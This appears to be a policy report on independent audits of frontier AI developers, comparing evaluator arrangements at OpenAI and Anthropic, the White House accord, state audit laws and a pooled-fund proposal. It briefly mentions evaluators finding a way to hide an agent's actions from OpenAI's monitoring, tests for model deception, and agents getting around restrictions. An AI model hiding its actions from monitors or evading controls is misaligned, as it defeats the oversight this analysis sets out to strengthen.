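Under the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether its models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

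OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore can't use Apollo to report a problem quietly. Prison monitors under the torture treaty don't face this restriction.

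METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. It will see the chains of thought of several models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce is allowed to publish results only about released models, although a dangerous model can do harm before its release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

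Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Turning OpenAI down suggests independence, but Goodfire has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if it might still sell.

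Critics said none of this amounted to the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him, said OpenAI was trying to "quietly walk back" the promise. Transluce itself says its access is not employee-like.

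OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but agrees that they fall short of the pledge, as their terms show.

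### Shared funders, friends and views

Another objection is that evaluators and developers belong to the same small community. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Apollo and Redwood have received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

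These ties don't show that anyone has softened a report. METR and Redwood found serious flaws at OpenAI, and METR complained about its testing time there. But the closest ties are with Anthropic, so evaluators' frankness about OpenAI is only partly reassuring.

Shared views may do more harm than friendship, because they influence which questions evaluators think to ask. People who enter the field because they fear an AI catastrophe will look hard for signs of one, and may pay less attention to a model that gives bad medical advice or discriminates against job applicants. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "industry and ideological capture" and want evaluators to examine everyday uses of AI too. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations, so they also have an interest in how the field develops.

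Excluding everyone with connections would be a hard way to avoid the problem, since few people can evaluate these models and many of them learned how at the leading developers. A better remedy is to use evaluators with different backgrounds. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to give several groups the same access that the developers' own safety staff have, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The signatories also call for evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and keep full editorial control. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover friendships, views or shared donors.

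### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
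4. An independent committee of the company's board reads both sets of reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Mondaq, the accord doesn't specify who counts as independent, what auditors should test or whether they should publish anything. No government agency supervises it, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. The accord does suggest that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

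The signatories agreed on dates at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December. According to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, by 31 December each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor, and the companies will announce a process for introducing internal controls. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then.

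These dates help outsiders notice if a company does nothing. But the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls. If each company also writes its own standards, its auditor may end up testing controls that the client chose, as PwC did at Facebook. An auditor could avoid this by insisting on a contract that lets it judge whether the standards are good enough.

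The accord also does not prevent a company from counting work it has already arranged toward its commitments. OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors support those commitments. METR's planned test of the monitoring system is close to what the third layer describes, but Transluce is assessing the quality of OpenAI's tests, which is only part of checking its controls.

### How the arrangements compare on the seven design features

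| Design feature | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing | None | None | None |
| Appointment | Anthropic chooses | OpenAI chooses and approves individual staff | No rule against the company choosing |
| Removal protection | None in law | None in law; the pilot lasts six weeks | No provision |
| Funding | METR's policy is not to take payment from developers for evaluations | No payment, but OpenAI provides computing and equipment | No rule |
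| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more | No minimum |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions and unreleased models are off limits | No duty to publish |
| Consequences | No outside body can order changes | A board committee gets the full report | A board committee should ensure repairs |

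Access is the strongest feature of these voluntary evaluations. METR can see more inside Anthropic than most of New York's bias auditors could see of hiring software, although no law requires Anthropic to allow this. But Anthropic can withdraw that access, and a developer under commercial pressure may be most tempted to do so when an evaluator finds something serious.

Refusing payment removes only part of an evaluator's dependence on the developer. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A nonprofit can't do its main work without access, so it may fear losing future access as much as a commercial auditor fears losing fees. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may be negotiating the terms of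 that assessment while it writes up the pilot.

A longer contract would reduce this pressure. A developer could commit to two or three years of access and agree that only a neutral arbitrator may end it early. The developer would still choose its first evaluator, but it could no longer respond to a bad report by declining to renew. The pooled fund that Anthropic has endorsed would handle payment, but evaluators would also need someone other than the developer to guarantee their access.

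Transluce has some protection if OpenAI restricts its work. It can appeal to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, and it will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The list lets readers judge how far to trust the report, though they still won't know what Transluce would have found with the access it was refused.

None of the published terms guarantees that an evaluator can come back to check repairs. METR and Redwood found a way to hide an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitoring, but the public has only OpenAI's word that the patch works. A return visit a few months later would let the evaluators test the patch themselves. It would cost much less than the first visit because they would already know where to look.

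## AI audit laws and proposals compared by design feature

Illinois is the only US state with a law that requires leading AI developers to have outside audits. California regulates who may work as an AI auditor but doesn't require developers to hire one. In the EU, developers can sign a voluntary code under which outsiders test their models. Two proposals in Congress would require audits twice a year. All the rules now in place leave the choice of auditor to the developer.

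### What the Illinois audit covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, applies its main duties, including the audit, to large frontier developers. These are companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue would be exempt from the audit, however powerful its models were.

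From January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it handles catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

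The developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. Law firms disagree about whether the audit covers the whole Act or only Section 10, the part on safety frameworks, but the text fairly clearly supports the narrower reading. The auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", while the same subsection also mentions materials that developers publish under "this Act", so the drafters evidently distinguished the two.

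Besides the framework, Section 10 covers the report that a developer publishes with each new model, the regular summaries it sends the state about risks from models it uses internally, and a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit doesn't cover the duties to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, disclose who owns the company, or protect whistleblowers.

The Illinois audit probably doesn't extend to "critical safety incident reporting", although a clause on federal law mentions audits of it as though Illinois required them. That clause only sets the conditions for accepting a federal audit instead. An auditor can still examine how a developer detects and responds to incidents, since every framework must cover this.

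### Who does the Illinois audit and who reads it

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee must not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so a court might have to decide whether a joint business like Accenture's partnership with Anthropic counts. The Act also doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve or bar the auditor from selling the developer other services.

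Auditors need "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. They don't need a licence, and no state body approves them or rechecks their work. A large accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in a few specialists.

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make it harder for a second team to recheck the audit, because it can't review evidence that the first team wasn't allowed to take away.

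The auditor's right of access covers materials but doesn't mention interviews with staff. The Act's whistleblower section protects certain employees who tell the state, a federal authority or responsible colleagues about dangers, but it doesn't list the auditor as a recipient of such reports. An engineer who wants to report a hidden problem may therefore be safer going to the attorney general than to the auditor.

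In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor must also describe its methods, the kind of information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports might not appear until 2029.

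The Act doesn't give any state body a right to the unredacted report. If officials ask for access, the developer can still make the redactions the law allows, such as those protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public records requests. The drafters must have expected officials to obtain some copies, perhaps from a cooperative developer or through a lawsuit, but the clause gives officials no power to demand one. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy permits. Without the original, though, the state can judge no better than the public whether a redaction protects a secret or just hides something embarrassing.

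Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered by the audit requirement, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

### California regulates the auditors

AB 1405, one of two laws on auditors that California passed in September 2026, requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register with the Government Operations Agency from 2029. According to Mondaq, registered auditors may not review their own earlier work, and must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the audited matter at the client within the past 12 months. The agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the register, a check that Illinois lacks.

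SB 813 creates an optional higher status, the independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The law gives it no right of access, so it sees only what the company agrees to show it. A company sued over harm from its AI can cite an IVO's audit as evidence, but the audit isn't conclusive.

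CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records the bill's successive versions. At first, private bodies would have certified AI models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier. A later version would have created a state commission with the power to charge fees, but legislators removed all these provisions.

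Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September to speed up both laws. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by May 2027 instead of January 2028. Mondaq gives two dates for when the register opens, 1 May and 1 December 2027. A future governor could revoke the order, but the later deadlines in the statutes would still apply.

The order also led to a report with much stronger recommendations, which the agency published in November after consulting four outside experts. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent checks during training, development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Licensed IVOs would do the checks and give regulators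 their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

The report recommends that California consider having officials assign auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. But Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, quoted in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), points out that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditor.

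The report also suggests a surcharge on audit fees to fund a public computing service for AI. This could discourage thorough audits. With a 20 percent surcharge, a $5 million audit costs $6 million and a $10 million audit costs $12 million, so a developer that can influence the scope saves $6 million by choosing the smaller audit, instead of $5 million without the surcharge. A levy on revenue or computing power would raise money without making thorough audits more expensive.

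These recommendations have no force until legislators act on them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature, starting in January, to require standards and independent verification.

### Audit duties that didn't survive

California nearly required audits two years before Illinois did. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required a yearly independent audit of the largest developers and let the attorney general read the unredacted report, according to LegiPlex. The Illinois audit requirement closely resembles this one but doesn't give the attorney general a right to the unredacted report.

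SB 53, a scaled-down successor, became law in 2025. One version would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement shortly before the final vote. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required yearly audits, but the final law doesn't. These removals fit Terry Moe's account of legislative compromise, though the shortage of qualified auditors was also a legitimate reason to wait.

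Kalkar and colleagues list smaller steps taken by other states. Connecticut is testing a scheme with up to five IVOs, and companies that pass can use the result as support in civil cases. Virginia commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence that the state could withdraw if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

### The EU code and two federal proposals

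The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to society. They can show compliance by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified outside evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one already assessed. They can also skip outside testing if they searched early for evaluators and found none, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty. A developer could exploit the second exception by offering terms that good evaluators turn down.

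Signatories also promise to give some independent evaluators free access to a model after release. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, it can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

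In the US Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department. The draft Great American AI Act also provides for audits twice a year. Its IVOs would get their licences mainly from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That might attract more auditors, but it removes much of the threat that keeps auditors honest in the incentive model of auditing, so the risk of losing their licence would have to be the main deterrent.

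In the table, a dash marks a point that Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the federal proposals doesn't cover.

| Design feature | Illinois | California now | California, recommended | EU code of practice | Federal proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing | State law requires yearly audits from 2028 | State laws govern auditors but require no audits | None until legislators act | Voluntary code under a binding law | Neither has passed |
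| Appointment | Developer chooses; no licence needed | Client chooses; auditors must register from 2029 | Licensed IVOs; the state might assign them | Developer chooses | Government licenses IVOs |
| Removal protection | None | None | Not settled | None | – |
| Funding | Developer pays; fee can't depend on the result | Client may pay an IVO at market rates, on the same condition | Left to legislators | Developer pays or provides free access | – |
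| Access | "Reasonably necessary" materials, under the developer's security rules | No right of access | Enough access for continuing checks | Enough access and information for the tests | – |
| Publication | Redacted report for the state and the public | IVOs report yearly on their own methods and funding | Unredacted findings for regulators | Reports to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where needed | – |
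| Consequences, with oversight of the monitor itself | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million; nobody checks auditors | Auditors can lose their registration or IVO status | Emergency shutdown orders; IVOs can lose their licence | Fines under the AI Act; no separate body checks evaluators | IVOs need a licence; the draft Act limits lawsuits against them |

Illinois has the firmest duty to hold an audit but does not oversee auditors. California does oversee them, but lacks an equally firm duty to hold an audit. A developer subject to both states' laws could hire a California-registered auditor for its Illinois audit, but the Illinois Act does not require this.

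### Federal law could end the Illinois audits before they begin

The Great American AI Act draft would override some state laws on AI. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI rules, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. President Trump had already told the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Unlike an executive order, an act of Congress can override a state law, and Congress has until the end of 2027 to pass one before the Illinois audits start. Agreement won't be easy, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI regulation.

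Under the Illinois Act, the state's emergency management agency can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's requirements if it includes independent audits and is at least roughly as strict. A developer that opts for the federal rules and then breaks them also breaks Illinois law. The White House accord wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't legally require audits.

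Congress could override state law without meeting the Illinois conditions. It could replace yearly audits with stricter ones twice a year, or remove them entirely. A federal duty would also depend on the Commerce Department licensing auditors. If a later administration licensed no one, developers would have a legal duty they couldn't fulfil, much as India had an anti-corruption law for five years without an ombudsman. Congress could guard against this by accepting state-licensed auditors whenever too few federally licensed ones were available.

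### A pooled fund and an arbitrator

Kalkar and colleagues would divide the tasks of choosing, paying and supervising auditors among separate bodies, instead of leaving them to developers. A designation body would decide which organisations qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs) and for what kind of work, so an expert in classroom software couldn't automatically audit a model's hacking abilities. It would recheck a random sample of IVOs' work, high-stakes audits, and audits that draw credible complaints. An IVO whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and could lose its status after serious or repeated failures.

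A fund administrator, housed within the designation body but governed separately, would collect compulsory fees from developers, based partly on how much work each developer's audits were likely to need. Suppose the audits of five developers cost $40 million a year in total, and their expected workloads are in the ratio 3:3:2:1:1. If fees depended on workload alone, the first two developers would pay $12 million each, the third $8 million and the last two $4 million each. A developer would pay the same amount whichever IVO audited it and whatever the IVO found.

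IVOs would bid for each audit by submitting a plan that covers the questions, the methods and the evidence they need. The administrator would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices, so that an IVO wouldn't win by leaving things out to lower its price. A developer could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't choose a replacement. The IVO would be paid as it completed agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for finding more faults.

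Part of the fund would be reserved for backchecks, meaning repeat tests and second opinions, which neither the developer nor the original IVO could block. IVOs would get their assignments mostly through bids and rotation, whereas the Gujarat trial assigned auditors at random. A lottery among the bids that pass the quality test would be closer to the trial's method and would leave the administrator less room for favouritism.

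An arbitrator would make binding decisions when a developer and an IVO disagreed about access. A separate panel of IVOs would review disputes about the findings.

The developer and the designation body would receive the full report, and so would a regulator or court if the developer had to correct something. Standards bodies would get anonymous data about problems that recur across audits. The public would get a short statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits. Illinois gives the public more, a redacted copy of the whole report, but gives the state less. A law could combine the Illinois rule for the public with full access for regulators.

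An IVO in this scheme supplies evidence and doesn't decide whether a developer may release a model, so its effect would depend on what powers legislators give regulators. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that, according to Kalkar and colleagues, would limit government action to cases where an evaluation finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under that rule, an IVO could report serious weaknesses year after year without officials being able to act.

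The scheme also needs many new institutions, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge. A government could leave any of them without members or money. A legislature could reduce this risk by creating the fund administrator and the arbitrator first, since they address the developer's two main sources of control, and by letting an existing agency designate the IVOs.

### Skilled persons and the Oversight Board trust

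Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already require a bank or other financial firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person", often an accountant, lawyer or consultant. Either the firm appoints a reviewer acceptable to the regulator, or the regulator appoints one itself. The firm pays in both cases, and the regulator gets the report.

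Letting the regulator set the questions and pick the reviewer for one firm at a time avoids some of the work of running a pooled fund. Reviewers still have a reason to please the regulator, which can send them more business, but a regulator usually has less interest than the firm in hiding the firm's faults. This approach also depends on the regulator noticing that something might be wrong, whereas a yearly audit can find trouble that nobody suspected.

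Skilled person reports are normally confidential, which can delay public accountability. In 2014 the authority commissioned a review of how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling business customers. The reviewer, Promontory, delivered its report in 2016 and found widespread mistreatment. The authority published only a summary, and a parliamentary committee published the full report in February 2018.

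Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, through an irrevocable trust. Meta put in $130 million, enough for about six years, and couldn't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. The trust's company employs the board members, and trustees with fixed terms must agree before it ends a member's contract. A similar trust would help an AI evaluator that worries about losing access or funding next year, as long as the agreement also guaranteed access.

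Kalkar and colleagues point out that Meta's Oversight Board still relies on the company to top up its trust. Money already in the trust protects members from being punished for a particular decision, but not from pressure as the balance runs down. Meta also decides how much influence the board has. In January 2025 it announced major changes to its content rules, and the board later criticised the company for acting hastily and outside its regular procedure. A compulsory levy is safer than a trust because a company can't decide to stop paying it.

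### When a developer refuses to hand over its logs

Suppose that in 2028 an auditor asks a large AI developer for six months of incident logs. The developer has promised in its framework that staff will investigate every case in which an AI agent gets around its restrictions. It refuses to provide the logs, saying they contain trade secrets, and instead offers a table of 14 incidents compiled by its staff. The auditor can't tell from the table whether the staff left any incidents out.

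In Illinois, the developer would have a weak argument that incident reporting falls outside the audit, because the auditor is checking whether the developer followed its own framework, which Section 10 covers. Its appeal to secrecy is also weak, because the Act doesn't list secrecy as a reason to withhold evidence the auditor needs. The Act does let the developer control how the auditor handles sensitive material, for example by requiring the auditor to read the logs on site.

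The developer may still claim that the logs aren't "reasonably necessary", and the Act doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute. The auditor can't sue under the Act, and no agency can order the developer to open the files. The auditor can accept the table, resign, or finish the audit and report the refusal. If the auditor resigns, the developer can hire someone less demanding, and the Act doesn't require either of them to tell the public why the first auditor left.

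The one good option for an auditor that stays is to report the refusal as a material deviation from the law, because the duty to grant access is part of Section 10. But the developer prepares the public version of the report and might redact the details by claiming that they reveal trade secrets. It would have to describe and justify the redaction, which might alert the attorney general.

The attorney general could sue, arguing that an audit done without necessary evidence doesn't meet the law's requirements. During the case, the state could ask the court to order the developer to produce the logs and the unredacted report. This could take a year or more, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. If the logs would reveal a failure that costs $20 million to fix, withholding them would be cheaper even if a $1 million fine were certain. The developer's main reason to cooperate would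 be to protect its reputation.

Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the dispute would probably begin before the audit. The IVO would list the incident logs in its plan, and the designation body would check that the request was proportionate. The developer could then offer its table instead. If the IVO rejected the table, the arbitrator would decide, and might order the developer to let the IVO read the original logs in a secure room and compare them with the table.

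If the developer defied the arbitrator, the IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. The developer would then not pass, and couldn't hire another IVO to pass it. The designation body would see the full record, and the public statement would have to mention the missing evidence. The IVO would still get paid for completing its work, and the developer would have no say in the IVO's next assignment.

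The developer could still gain by delaying. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a three-month arbitration could end after the developer has replaced the model in dispute. A law could require the arbitrator to decide within two weeks, and could fine the developer for each day until it complies. Illinois already imposes a daily fine for a smaller violation, charging a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its ownership statement.

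### Are there enough auditors?

A small profession could carry out mandatory audits, though critics can fairly say that few people are qualified to do them. Apollo's project at OpenAI takes six people four months, or 24 person-months. If six developers each needed an audit of that size twice a year, the work would total 288 person-months, enough to occupy 24 people full time. Audits three times as large would need 72 people.

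A small pool of evaluators also makes independence harder to protect. An administrator may find that only two teams can do a job and that one of them has a conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues would let several organisations combine their experts, with one organisation responsible for the result. They also propose spending part of the fund on training, and slipping disguised test cases into evaluators' routine work to measure how good they are.

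Legislators could phase the audits in. Illinois has left about 18 months between passing its law and the first audits, which gives audit firms time to hire. These firms won't train many specialists for audits that might never become compulsory, so legislators who wait for enough auditors before passing a law could wait indefinitely.

### Leaks and lost evidence

An auditor who works for several developers could leak one company's methods to another, and hackers could steal a model through an auditor with poor security. Kalkar and colleagues would have the designation body check the security of IVOs and their staff before they see any confidential material. IVOs would sign confidentiality agreements and work in controlled rooms or computer systems. An IVO that mishandled secrets could lose its status and face legal action.

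Secrecy rules can also conflict with the need to keep evidence. An Illinois developer may forbid its auditor to copy or keep materials, while California's AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep supporting documents for ten years. A firm might therefore be unable to satisfy both states with one audit. One solution would be to leave the evidence in a sealed archive at the developer and give the auditor a digital fingerprint of each file. A later reviewer could then use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody had changed the files.

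### Who controls the administrator?

A pooled fund moves power from the developer to whoever runs the fund, and the industry would have strong reason to try to influence that person. Kalkar and colleagues propose barring developers and IVOs from governing the fund and having a committee with fixed terms oversee assignments. A public body would approve its budget, and outside auditors would check its accounts each year.

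American drug regulation, which Kalkar and colleagues cite as a model, shows that companies can still influence a regulator when the fees they pay are compulsory. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the government's review of new medicines. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the regulator negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. A permanent levy would give AI developers fewer chances to bargain, but it would not stop a hostile government from appointing a compliant administrator or cutting the budget, as the SEC can do with the PCAOB.

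Capture would do less damage if the administrator had little discretion. Published rules and a lottery among qualified IVOs would make it harder for the administrator to steer an audit towards a friendly firm. The proposal to withhold findings from the administrator also helps, because the administrator can't easily punish an IVO for conclusions it hasn't seen.

### Audits against the developer's own promises

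The Illinois audit checks whether a developer follows a framework that the developer writes itself. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including security and risks from internal use, but doesn't require any particular level of safety. A developer would therefore be less likely to fail its audit if it promised only to "consider appropriate measures" than if it promised to pause training whenever a model passes a certain danger threshold.

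Developers can also be fined for breaking their framework, which gives them a further reason to promise little. They can change the framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a developer that expects to miss a commitment could weaken it before the auditor arrives. An auditor could discourage this by listing every commitment weakened since the last audit, although the Act doesn't require it to.

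The Illinois audit covers only catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to examine everyday harms too. They would base the audit requirement on how people use a system, so the same model might need an audit for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails. Their approach would cover more of the harm that people already experience, but it would need far more auditors and could distract them from rare disasters. Separate audits with separate specialists would be safer than asking one team to examine everything.

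California's recommendation that the state set baseline standards would address the problem of developers writing their own tests, but only if the standards were specific enough that a developer could fail them. For example, if a standard required staff to review every serious alert within 24 hours, an auditor could pick 50 alerts at random and check the review times.
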